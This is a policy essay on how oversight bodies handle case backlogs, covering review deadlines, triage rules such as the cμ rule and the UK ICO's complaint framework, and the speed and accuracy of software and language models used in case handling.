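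The department met the first three targets, according to HHS's *Defendant's Status Report* (2022). In September 2022, just before the last deadline, it asked the court to change the order, and the hospitals opposed the request. It eventually reported that it had cut the backlog by 99.84%, to just over 600 appeals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog*.

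The order explains only part of the drop in the backlog. Pending appeals had already fallen by almost half between 2014 and 2018, before any lasting order was in force. When Boasberg heard the parties in October 2018, the department was already forecasting that it would clear the backlog by 2022, thanks to new funding and fewer appeals from the audits. Its lawyers argued that targets were therefore unnecessary, and the hospitals replied that targets would hold the department to its plan. The hospitals were probably right to want targets, because the forecast was not binding. But the backlog shrank mainly because of the new funding and the fall in new appeals, and the lawsuit may have mattered most by making the backlog embarrassing enough for Congress to fund its reduction. The 99.84% figure also does not separate judges' rulings from settlements and withdrawals.

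### What deadlines do to decisions

The best-known evidence that deadlines can make decisions worse comes from drug approvals. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aims to finish 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and ten or twelve months for others. A drug is not automatically approved if its review is late, so the pressure to meet the deadline comes from the agency's concern for its reputation and its need to have Congress renew the fees.

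In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how review deadlines affect drug approvals. Approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the withdrawal estimate is 1.3 to 27.8.

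FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and disputed that the link held after correction. Carpenter's team revised the data and still found a pattern. In 2012 he and other colleagues published a longer study that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that this happened because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

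A second objection is harder to answer with these data. Difficult drugs take longest to review, so they may cluster at the deadline and also cause more problems after approval, even if nobody rushed. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li partly addressed this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved then have more serious side effects. There is no obvious reason for difficult reviews to finish just before a holiday, so haste is the more likely cause.

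The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to medicines under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The fees also paid for extra staff, so the gains came from the money and the deadlines together. Without the money, a deadline might have led to hurried reviews without making decisions much faster.

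An oversight body could easily check for the same effect. If tribunals overturn a larger share of the decisions it made in the fortnight before a deadline than of comparable earlier ones, the deadline is causing errors. The comparison should account for how difficult the cases were, and it would miss mistakes that nobody appeals.

### A rule for AI disclosure disputes

A person who complains under Article 85 of the AI Act has no right to a decision, so a deadline has nothing to apply to. Any rule setting a deadline for decisions on redactions in AI developers' documents would first have to create that right.

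Deemed release would put the most pressure on a reviewer, but its errors would be irreversible. In a hypothetical year with 100 disputes, suppose the reviewer is late in 30 and 60% of redactions are unjustified. That share is close to the 59% of cases in which Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with a platform after seeing the content. Deemed release would correct 18 unjustified redactions sooner, but it would also permanently publish 12 passages that were rightly redacted. It would therefore be the better rule only if a wrongful release did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a longer wait for information that should be public. For a passage that would help someone attack a model or build a weapon, the harm could be hundreds of times greater. Developers would also bear the consequences of the reviewer's lateness, which they can't control.

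The default makes more sense when it falls on whoever caused the delay. A developer could have 20 working days to give the reviewer the full text and a reason for each redaction. If it sent nothing, its trade-secret redactions would lapse. If that happened in five of the 100 disputes, the text behind two justified redactions would become public, which the developers could have prevented by replying. Redactions for public safety or national security should not lapse, because the people put at risk did not miss the deadline. A daily penalty would be safer in those cases.

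When the reviewer is late, the reader should be able to go to a tribunal that can set a date for the ruling, as the Upper Tribunal did for EW. The developer's text would already be on file, so the tribunal could also decide the dispute itself if the reviewer missed that date. In the invented year, the 18 readers with a good case would still wait longer than they should, as a tradeoff for avoiding the 12 wrongful releases.

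Allowing one extension, with published reasons, would relieve some of the time pressure in the hardest cases, where the drug studies suggest haste is most dangerous. Legislators would also have to fund the reviewer to handle the number of disputes they expect. Otherwise the backlog would move to the tribunal, or the reviewer would meet its deadlines by approving redactions without reading them carefully.

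## Triage: which cases to take first, briefly or not at all

A body that can't decide every case carefully before its deadlines has to choose where its staff spend their time. Triage means sorting cases at intake into those to take first, those to handle briefly and those not to take at all. Even a body without a triage policy makes this choice, since taking cases in order of arrival also determines who waits.

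### Four orders of service

| Order | Main advantage | Who does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Similar waits for everyone | Everyone, once the queue is long |
| Newest first | Decisions while the information is still useful | Anyone the body doesn't reach quickly |
| Shortest first | Lowest average wait | People with complicated cases |
| By cost of delay | Least total harm from waiting | People with minor or laborious cases |

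Taking the shortest cases first can cut the average wait substantially. Suppose a body has one case that needs ten days of work and ten cases that need one day each. If staff start with the long case, the cases finish after 15 days on average. If they leave it until last, the average falls to 6.8 days, but the long case finishes after 20 days instead of ten.

The cμ rule ranks each case by c, the harm done by each day of waiting, multiplied by μ, the number of such cases that staff could decide in a day. Wayne Smith published a version for factory scheduling in 1956.

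Case A loses 10 units of value a day and needs two days of work. Its score is the daily loss divided by the days of work, which gives 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Case B loses only 3 units a day but needs half a day of work, so its score is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 and it goes first. Case A then waits half a day and loses 5 units. In the opposite order, case B would wait two days and lose 6. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring cases in a queue, so ranking by score gives the smallest total loss.

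The rule assumes that a case loses the same amount of value every day. If information instead loses half its remaining usefulness every six months, a new case loses about 11% of its original value in the first month. A case that has waited a year has a quarter of its original value left and loses less than 3% of that original value in the next month. If both cases require the same amount of work, the new one therefore scores about four times as high, and the rule puts the newest cases first.

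In the June 2026 quarter, the Australian regulator closed about 167 freedom-of-information reviews a month and received about 272. If it took them strictly in order, decisions on information with a six-month half-life would keep only 19% of their value, so a month's work would be equivalent to 31 fully useful decisions. If it instead decided 167 of the newest cases a month, each within about two weeks, the equivalent would be 157. But about 105 new applicants a month would join the 2,413 people already waiting, and nobody would be working on their cases. These people have the same right to a decision as the others and would lose it because of when they applied. Some would withdraw and reapply to be treated as new, which would add to the intake.

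US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides asylum applications from people already in the country, returned to interviewing the newest applicants first in January 2018, when about 311,000 cases were pending. It wanted to discourage people from applying mainly to get a work permit during a long wait. Far more people applied in later years, and the queue passed a million in 2023. In 2024 the agency began assigning some officers to the oldest cases while others continued with the newest.

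### Cases that never reach the front

Giving some cases priority makes the others wait longer. In the single-server model, if a body can close 100 cases a month and receives 95, a case waits about 0.19 months on average before work starts. If half the cases get priority, regardless of their content, they wait about 0.02 months and the rest wait about 0.36. The average wait is still 0.19 months because sorting cases doesn't add capacity.

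When a body receives more cases than it can decide, the backlog grows only among the cases without priority. Suppose the same body receives 60 priority and 50 ordinary cases a month. It decides all the priority cases quickly and has time for 40 of the others, so the ordinary queue grows by ten a month. If staff also rank the ordinary cases by score, the lowest-ranked ones may never reach the front, because higher-scoring cases keep arriving.

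Since 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has given priority to freedom of information complaints where there is a clear public interest in the information, for example because a lot of public money is at stake or the issue affects vulnerable people. It also considers whether the requester can put the information to public use, as a journalist might. Priority complaints should reach a caseworker in weeks. Other complaints waited more than nine months in early 2026, up from six a quarter earlier, and the ICO expected the wait to keep rising. Temporary staff funded by extra government money raised output only briefly.

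The ICO does not appear to have published an evaluation of the scheme. In March 2026, only about 0.1% of its open freedom-of-information complaints were more than a year old. That share will probably rise, because the wait before work starts is over nine months. The scheme is in tension with the principle in British freedom-of-information law that an authority should normally answer without regard to who is asking. A resident who wants a council's file on her own street has the same right as a journalist, but she is likely to wait much longer.

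Australia's regulator takes certain groups of reviews first, which it calls focus categories. One category, reviews of late agencies, would score well under the cμ rule because a letter to the agency is often all the work needed. Reviews outside the categories come last, which may be why hundreds from 2022 and 2023 were still open in June 2026. No published evaluation appears to separate the effect of the categories from that of extra staff.

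The same office has set a higher bar for investigating privacy complaints. Australia's Privacy Act lets the office decline a complaint if an investigation is not warranted in all the circumstances. That frees staff for serious complaints, but unless someone checks the declined ones, nobody can tell how many deserved an investigation.

### Britain's framework for data-protection complaints

The ICO has published much more about how it sorts data-protection complaints. In August 2025, when it consulted on a new approach, it forecast 45,000 to 55,000 complaints for the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a solicitors' letter threatening to sue. It received 76,743. The new framework began in February 2026. The technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the ICO had introduced it to address the backlog (Parallel Parliament's *Information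 Commissioner's Office* (2026)).

ICO staff first check that a complaint concerns personal information and that no other regulator should handle it. The ICO asks people to use its form and describe any harm. If essential details are missing, it may record the complaint without looking further, according to its *Data protection framework*.

Staff then apply eight criteria. They ask whether the problem has caused serious harm, whether it has significantly affected anyone, such as a child, and whether it has hurt a large number of people. They also consider whether a closer look would improve the organisation's practices, whether people have any choice about giving it their data, whether the issue is one of the ICO's strategic priorities, whether the ICO already knows about the problem, and the public interest. Staff are less likely to go further if the organisation seems to have complied with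 the law, has fixed the problem or is dealing with it properly.

The criteria have no weights, so two officers could reasonably rank the same complaint differently. Consultation respondents had asked for scoring matrices to make decisions more consistent, but the ICO chose to rely on training and judgement.

For harm, the ICO uses a three-level scale. The examples come from its own guidance, as Mishcon de Reya quotes it.

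| Level | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An employer answers a request for personal data two days late and omits a document, then apologises and supplies it | The effect is mild and short |
| Moderate | An employer wrongly tells another that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects the record within a month | The distress is real but not permanent |
| High | A school emails a child's medical details to all parents | The effect is serious and nobody can reverse it |

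This scale measures how bad the harm is, while the cμ rule measures how much worse it gets with waiting, so the two can rank cases in opposite orders. Nobody can recall the school's email, so a quick decision would mainly prevent another one. But someone could lose a job next week because of an uncorrected criminal record. The ICO partly allows for this, since it raises the level of harm if the organisation has not corrected the record promptly, or if a late reply made someone miss a deadline. But it gives more attention to the effects so far than to what a fast answer could still prevent.

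If a complaint meets enough of the criteria, a case officer takes it, asks both sides for more information if necessary and gives an outcome. The officer may find that the organisation has probably complied, tell it to do more, recommend changes or, rarely, refer it for enforcement. If the complaint doesn't meet enough of the criteria, the ICO may record it "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation. A complainant who disagrees with the outcome can ask for a review and add new details, and a reviewing officer replies within 30 days. Review requests are the most obvious way for the ICO to learn that a minor problem has become serious, so it relies on complainants knowing to write again.

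Recorded complaints still count towards a threshold. When an organisation attracts 12 complaints in a month, staff briefly review what the ICO knows about it. They may then contact the organisation, give it guidance, monitor it or do nothing, and they look at it again every six months for at least two years. They do not reopen the recorded complaints. The draft gave six complaints in two months as an example, so the final threshold is four times as high as a monthly rate.

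An organisation could attract 11 complaints every month, or 132 a year, without triggering a review. Some respondents warned that small organisations might never reach the threshold, and that others might manage their complaints to stay just below it. The ICO's *The proposed 'threshold approach'* defends using one threshold for organisations of every size, saying that it only indicates a possible problem, and says the ICO will look for ways to avoid missing small organisations. A large bank will reach 12 complaints simply because it has so many customers. Counting complaints per thousand customers would better separate good organisations from bad ones, though the ICO would need to know how many customers each has.

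The early figures are mixed. In January to March 2026, the ICO answered 23.2% of data-protection complaints within 90 days, down from 30.6% in the previous quarter. The share answered within six months rose from 52% to 67.6%, but it had been 97.6% a year earlier. Open cases were 124 days old on average, compared with 74. These figures are a weak test of the framework, because it was new that quarter and the ICO also received a record 22,680 complaints. The ICO expected a significant improvement the next quarter.

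Response times are likely to improve whether or not the framework works well, because a letter saying that the ICO has recorded a complaint is quick to send and presumably counts as a response. A better measure would be how many complaints staff investigate and how many they only record. Consultation respondents asked for those statistics, but the ICO did not promise them in its published reply.

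### Whether sorting counts as investigating

In a post on Inforrm, David Erdos, the Cambridge law professor who links the rise in complaints to weak enforcement, objected to the draft. The ICO had described its duty as investigating to the extent it considers appropriate. Erdos argues that the law sets an objective standard, which a tribunal can check. The ICO must also tell complainants the outcome of the investigation, which he argues it can't do without investigating. He fears that even a clear case such as EW's, in which a council refused a young person's requests for his data, could be recorded but not investigated.

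Mishcon de Reya made a similar argument against the final framework in a letter on behalf of Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group. The firm accepted that the ICO can choose how deeply to investigate, but said it can't refuse to investigate. An investigation should lead to a view on whether the organisation probably broke the law. Sorting cases by harm can't produce that view, because an obvious breach may do little damage.

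The ICO replied that its initial sorting legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources, according to *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) by the Good Law Project, which campaigns through lawsuits and is backing the challenge. In its consultation response, *The overall approach*, the ICO says that it will investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate" and that the law leaves it to decide whether to go further. It also says that at busy times even some high-harm complaints may have to wait.

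The dispute is mainly about whether checking a complaint form against a list of criteria is enough. The ICO has a reasonable case when the form shows that the organisation probably complied, but a weaker one when staff only record a likely breach because the harm was small, without telling the complainant whether the law was probably broken. Even Delo, whose complaint the ICO closed early, learned that Wise had probably complied. The ICO could meet much of the objection by adding a sentence to each letter saying whether a breach seems likely, which would take a few minutes per case. Where the form doesn't contain enough information to tell, asking the organisation one question might be enough to decide.

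The campaigners also overstate how automatic the sorting is. The Good Law Project writes that the ICO shelves complaints of low or moderate harm, but harm is one of eight criteria, and a complaint about minor harm to thousands of people could still qualify. The ICO has also promised to avoid blanket exclusions. Staff with 31,000 open cases may still treat the harm level as decisive, but the statistics that could show whether they do are missing. In June 2026 the Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO used the framework over the coming months and sue if it ignored valid complaints.

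Twelve of the 81 consultation responses raised a different worry, that organisations would take less care if they knew the ICO would not investigate minor breaches. One cited research in behavioural economics suggesting that the certainty of enforcement matters more than its severity. The ICO rejected this, arguing that concentrating on serious cases would give organisations a stronger incentive to comply. That may be true of serious breaches, but a company that often answers data requests a little late can now read a published description of low harm that closely resembles its own conduct.

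### Rejection for faults in the paperwork

Oversight bodies can also shrink their backlogs by rejecting cases at intake. In the year to June 2026, nine Indian information commissions returned 37,701 cases to applicants without issuing an order, often for faults such as missing page numbers.

Returning appeals because their pages are unnumbered is triage by a criterion that has nothing to do with the case. An unnumbered appeal may concern a pension that a family depends on, and once the pages are numbered, it takes no longer to decide than any other. Clerks could number them in a minute or two. The rule also favours people who can afford a lawyer or have appealed before. Returning cases lowers the commission's pending total, and applicants who then give up disappear from the record.

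Some checks at intake are useful. A body can't review a refusal if the applicant has not said which authority refused, and it should send a misdirected complaint elsewhere at once. If the applicant can fix the fault, it is fair to register the case on the day it arrives, ask for the missing item and keep the applicant's place in the queue. The British practice of recording complaints that lack information without taking them further carries a milder version of the same risk, because people who write badly may have serious problems, but they do get a letter and can ask for a review.

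### Deciding similar cases together

Many cases raise the same question, and answering it once saves more work than any choice of which case to take first. In *Inside the Agency Class Action* (2017), the law professors Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Adam Zimmerman studied how US agencies do this and found that group procedures could help agencies pool evidence, decide consistently and give people with small claims better access to lawyers and experts.

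One example is the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries, where more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. From 2002 the officials who decide these claims handled them together and heard six test cases on the general scientific theories. They rejected all six in 2009 and 2010. The rulings did not formally bind the other families, but most of the remaining claims then ended without a full hearing. The test cases drew on far more expert evidence than a single claim normally would, but they took seven to eight years, while thousands of other families waited.

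Medicare, the other main example of overload in US appeals, settled many of its cases. In 2014 it offered hospitals 68% of the disputed sum on one type of claim for short hospital stays if they dropped their appeals. About 2,000 hospitals accepted, settling more than 300,000 claims. This cleared a large part of the queue without ruling on the claims, so hospitals with strong claims lost money and those with weak ones gained it.

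A body can also decide a random sample of one party's claims and apply the result to the rest. Medicare judges have tried this with hospitals and other providers that agree to it. The method works for a provider with hundreds of claims for money, because overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel out. It doesn't suit people with one complaint each, because they have no other claims to offset an error.

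British tribunals can choose a lead case and pause the related ones. The ruling then binds the others unless a party shows within 28 days that its case is different. This gives everyone an outcome and a chance to object. The ICO's complaint threshold does not, because the ICO may act on a pattern of complaints without reopening any of them. To limit the wait, a body should pick a lead case that is ready to decide, set a date for deciding it, and resume the paused cases if the body misses that date.

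### Charging for reviewers' time

Every method so far needs someone to judge what a case is about. Naito proposes to limit the load on reviewers without any such judgement, which AI could get wrong and people have no time for. Staff or simple software would count features of each submission, such as its length and number of attachments, and divide each count by the median for past submissions. The score is the product of these ratios, each raised to a weight, and any ratio below one counts as one:

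S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

If the median complaint has ten pages and three attachments, a 40-page complaint with six attachments would score 4 × 2 = 8 when both weights are one. A short complaint with many attachments does not get a lower score for being short. Submissions above a set score, or beyond a person's allowance, cost the sender extra, and the cost rises with the score.

Naito proposes making a verified person wait for each extra submission rather than charging a fee, because a fee that deterred a rich company would shut out everyone else. The reviewing body would also cap the hours its reviewers work on cases, so that a flood of submissions could lengthen the queue but not make reviews less thorough.

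Evidence from patent offices gives the idea some support. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent documents grew longer where length was effectively free, which is why Naito scores several features together. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge. In Naito's simulations, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with extra reviewers alone, but loses this advantage in most runs if its effect fades within about six years. The effect may well fade sooner, since AI is good at rewriting text to fit limits.

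The scheme suits patents better than complaints. A patent examiner compares claims with earlier documents, so the work grows with the number of claims and documents. A complaint that says only "the bank's system refused me and won't explain" could take months to investigate, while a 40-page complaint about a late reply may need one letter. Waiting is also harder for someone with two jobs or a disability. EU data-protection authorities would also have a legal problem, since they can't refuse complaints merely because one person sends many.

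The score is better used in the cμ rule. Naito suggests that each institution check its score against records of how long past reviews took. A body that did so could estimate μ from the same features and use it to order its cases, without charging anyone. It could also see from the records whether the features predicted handling time badly.

### A triage rule for an AI oversight body

Market surveillance authorities write their own procedures for complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act, so they could adopt a triage rule without new legislation. The rule should group all complaints about the same AI system into one case and rank the systems. Complaint counts are a poor guide to how many people a system affects, because job applicants rarely know when software has rejected them, and a campaign can easily produce hundreds of AI-written complaints about a trivial fault. The authority should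 therefore ask the organisation responsible for the system how many people it affects.

Four criteria are enough for a score:

- **Severity:** how much harm the alleged fault does to each person.
- **Number affected:** how many people it newly affects each day.
- **Reversibility:** how much of the harm a later ruling could still repair, for example through back payments.
- **Time until the system changes:** how long a ruling could go on preventing harm.

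The first three give the loss per day of waiting, and dividing that loss by the days of work gives the cμ score. The numbers below are invented.

| Complaint | People a day | Severity | Share a late ruling can't repair | Loss a day | Days of work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that makes sexual images of real people | 2 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Chatbot that doesn't reveal it is AI | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 2 | 5 |
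| Program that wrongly refuses a benefit | 6 | 5 | 50% | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Hiring tool that marks down older applicants | 20 | 5 | 80% | 80 | 40 | 2 |

The hiring tool should go last, even though it does the most harm. Taking the other three cases first delays it by eight days, which allows 640 units of harm at 80 a day. Starting with the hiring tool would delay the other three by 40 days, which would allow 1,800 units at their combined 45 a day. But if small cases kept arriving, staff would never start on the hiring tool, so the authority should reserve a team for long investigations.

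The fourth criterion works as a cut-off. If the employer will replace the hiring tool in 30 days and the investigation takes 40, the ruling will come too late to protect applicants from the tool. It would then be useful only for compensation and precedent, and the authority should take a faster step, such as asking the employer to suspend the tool. In a dispute over redactions in a model's safety report, staff would compare the time needed for a ruling with the time left before the model is likely to be replaced.

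The severity points are value judgements, whether staff or software assign them, and the authority should publish them so that people can challenge them. Rough bands are enough for most cases, since the scores above differ by a factor of ten.

Every case also needs a maximum wait, such as six months, after which it goes to the front whatever its score. If intake exceeds capacity, the authority can't investigate everything within that time, so it can only guarantee an answer, which may be a ruling or a short refusal with reasons. The refusal should say whether a breach seems likely and where else the person can go. A refusal after two weeks is better than one after six months, because the person can still act on it.

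Finally, the authority should investigate a random sample of the cases it declined. Suppose it receives 5,000 complaints a year, has time to investigate 1,000 and declines 4,000. It draws 200 of the declined complaints at random, and staff who don't know they were declined investigate them in full. If 20 involve a breach that deserved action, the rate of wrongful rejection is about 10%, or roughly 7% to 15% allowing for sampling error. The authority has therefore probably turned away between 260 and 600 complaints that deserved action.

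Those 200 investigations would use a fifth of its capacity, which is a large share. It could halve the sample after the first year and accept a wider margin of error. The sample would also partly answer the objection about deterrence, since every declined complaint would have a one-in-20 chance of a full investigation, and no organisation could be sure that a minor breach would go uninvestigated.

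Requests for review can't replace the random sample, because they come only from people who persist, while the sample includes people who gave up after the first letter. Complaints to the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which received 47 about the ICO in 2025/26 and upheld none, have the same limitation. The authority should draw extra cases from groups that the criteria may treat badly, such as complaints about small organisations or from people writing in a second language, and weight the results to correct for the extra cases. If wrongful rejections are twice as common in these groups, the authority can change the criteria before the next year's complaints arrive.

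## Software in case handling: speed, accuracy and sign-off

Software can shorten the work on each case, whereas triage changes the order in which a body takes them. Staff register a case, sort it, ask for evidence, search and redact documents, draft and make the decision, and tell the parties. For almost every one of these steps, at least one public body uses software as of late 2026. Few bodies let software make the decision, and few publish its error rate.

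### From registration to the final letter

The UK regulator, the ICO, has automated the registration of emailed complaints as cases. Doing this by hand took 12 to 15 minutes per complaint and occupied the equivalent of 9.5 full-time staff, according to the ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*, the tool's entry on the government's website. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now reads each email and picks out details such as who is complaining and about which organisation. Ordinary software checks the result, looks up the organisation in the regulator's database (allowing for spelling mistakes) and puts the case in a queue. Emails that fail the checks go to a person. The ICO expected the system to create over 90% of its cases, or about 5,700 a month. A case officer still has to compare each new case with the original email, partly because a wrong match could send someone's complaint to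 a stranger.

The tool plays no part in deciding a case's priority or outcome, though software could help sort cases by estimating how long each will take.

Most of the time taken by an evidence request is spent waiting for a reply. Software can send the letter, chase a late reply and check whether the reply answers every question, but it cannot make an organisation respond.

American agencies use software most for searching and redacting. By early 2025, 18.6% of the agencies that responded to a government survey used AI or machine learning to process information requests, according to *FOIA Compliance through the 2024 Records Management Self-Assessment* (2025) by OGIS, the US freedom-of-information ombudsman. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA's Future*, found that most of this "AI" was software that lawyers already used to prepare for trials. The software searches for keywords, removes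 duplicates and blacks out social security and telephone numbers.

A more powerful method is technology-assisted review, in which people mark some documents as relevant and a model uses these examples to find the rest. An American court first approved it in 2012, but many requesters and agencies still argue over search keywords. Software has more trouble with exemptions that depend on judgement, such as those for trade secrets and internal deliberations, than with information that follows a fixed pattern of digits.

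There is little evidence that these tools shorten queues. The Justice Department's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) lists among the year's achievements a backlog cut by more than half, despite nearly 20% more requests, and the purchase of new technology. The technology may have helped, but a department can also cut a backlog by moving staff or closing easy requests first.

Language models have changed drafting more than any other step in case handling. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that drafts rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals from the hearing transcript and the case file. Officials said it could cut several hours of writing to minutes and that a human referee would review every draft.

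To find software that makes decisions itself, one has to look at an older kind of model. The US government must declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret. The State Department (2024) trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables because there were now more cables than people could read. The model decided about 80% of them and left the rest to people, according to the department's slides. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* reports that the model matched human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 and cut staff hours by at least 60%.

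Those agreement rates are less impressive than they look. The slides show 98% of cables declassified and 2% exempted, so a program that released everything would also have agreed with reviewers about 98% of the time. People then re-checked a random sample of the model's decisions and agreed with about 99% of them. If the model decided 80% of the 78,000 cables, people would disagree with its decisions on about 600. That may be acceptable for 25-year-old reports on trade talks, but not if some of the 600 name informants.

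Software can also write and translate the final letter. But the letter must give the real reason for the decision, and a model that did not make the decision may produce a plausible reason that nobody relied on.

### Why one faster step helps less than expected

Suppose drafting is 60% of the work on a case and software halves it. The other 40% takes as long as before and drafting now takes 30%, so a case needs 70% of the original time. Output rises by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or 1.43. In general, if software makes a share p of the work s times as fast:

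output = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967.

| Change | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Drafting (60% of the work) takes half as long | 1.43 |
| Drafting takes a tenth as long | 2.17 |
| Drafting takes no time at all | 2.50 |
| Drafting takes half as long, but checking the drafts adds 10% of the original time | 1.25 |

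Automatic registration saves up to 15 minutes per complaint, which is about 3% of the work on one that takes eight hours. The saving matters much more for complaints that the ICO only records. If handling one takes an hour, saving the full 15 minutes would raise output by a third, though the officer's check uses up part of that time. The ICO's freedom-of-information unit has to issue a decision in most cases, and the ICO reported in early 2026 that its technical improvements there would not be enough to outpace rising intake.

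If Australia's regulator had closed reviews 1.43 times as fast in the June 2026 quarter, it would have closed about 715 instead of 500, still fewer than the 817 it received. The real gain would have been far smaller, because only 24 of the 500 closures required someone to draft a ruling.

Sign-off can become the next limit on output. Suppose a body's caseworkers prepare 100 drafts a month and its commissioners have time to read and sign 110. If faster drafting raises the caseworkers' output to 143, the commissioners still sign only 110, so the number of signed decisions rises by 10% and the backlog of unsigned drafts grows by 33 a month. The body could appoint more commissioners or, if the law allows, let senior staff sign routine cases. It could also let commissioners read less of each file, which is the most likely outcome because it costs nothing.

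### How accurate the drafts are

In April 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published results from trials of two AI tools for asylum decisions. One summarised interview transcripts and saved officials 23 minutes per case. The other found and summarised policy information on applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. The team removed 9% of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. In ordinary use, officials would have had to find those summaries themselves. The time savings also don't show whether the asylum decisions were as good as before.

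A randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), gives better evidence on quality. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, some without AI, some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. The students got between 34% and 140% more done with AI in the tasks where the gain was statistically significant, and their work was better in most of them. Work done with o1-preview contained more invented material than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about the same amount. This is a reason for an oversight body to choose a tool that retrieves the law and links to it.

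In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was and largely ignored precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. In a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 applied the legally correct rule to a dispute over a car accident every time, while federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

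That result may appeal to an oversight body that wants consistent decisions, but the researchers wrote the facts of both cases, so the models never had to work out what had happened. Establishing the facts is most of the work in a complaint about a hiring tool. Applying the rules strictly can also be wrong when the law requires a judgement of proportionality, as much of data-protection law does.

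All the models in these studies were old by late 2026, and current ones make fewer mistakes. Older figures are therefore out of date, such as a 2024 finding by Stanford researchers that specialised legal research tools gave false answers to between a sixth and a third of test questions. A body still has to measure the errors of the tool it uses on its own cases, and again whenever it changes the model. The ICO had switched to GPT-4.1 by April 2026. The performance figures in its record are OpenAI's own scores on general tests, including 46% on a mathematics competition, and don't measure how often the model misreads an emailed complaint.

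### Whether the person signing notices

Human sign-off protects people only if the signer catches mistakes. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested this with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases using a language model's suggestions, and the researchers planted errors in half of the suggestions given to one group. That group's accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% in the group that saw only correct suggestions. Adjudication differs from medicine, and caseworkers usually have more time than doctors, but the trial shows that trained professionals can make mistakes by following wrong advice they are free to ignore.

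Evidence on officials is mixed, and it is older or concerns other software. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, Dutch participants, including civil servants, did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. They showed some sign of following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a computer's risk score before deciding on bail. In their analysis, published in 2025, the score did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. Officials may therefore ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice.

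Better software can lead to worse decisions if the people who sign off on its drafts check them less carefully. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious error and the signer catches 80% of these, so 2% of decisions go out wrong. A new model halves the error rate to 5%, but after months of good drafts the signer reads less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors, so 3.5% of decisions go out wrong.

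An oversight body can measure how well its signers check drafts by planting errors in some of them. Airport security software similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The body could put a few drafts with a known mistake into each signer's queue every month, count how many come back corrected and withdraw any uncorrected ones before anyone sends them. If the share corrected falls, signers need fewer cases a day or a different way of reading, such as writing down a provisional view before opening the draft.

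### Checking decisions in large numbers

Bodies that decide many thousands of cases had quality control long before language models, and the best study of it is discouraging. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals about benefits for former soldiers, picked 5% of its draft decisions at random for review by a team of lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Because the selection was random, Daniel Ho and colleagues could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases directly in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), which covers almost 600,000 cases.

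The reviews had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions about as often as others, and the court above the Board overturned them about as often. Ho and colleagues traced the failure to the programme's other purpose, producing the Board's official accuracy score. Every error the lawyers recorded lowered the score, so the Board had a reason to count only the most obvious mistakes. It reported high accuracy for years while the court sent back most of the decisions it reviewed.

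If an oversight body's managers have promised that a new AI drafting tool is 98% accurate, the people who check its drafts will feel pressure to find few errors. The checkers should therefore report to someone who isn't responsible for the tool's success, and the body should compare their results with the decisions that tribunals later overturn.

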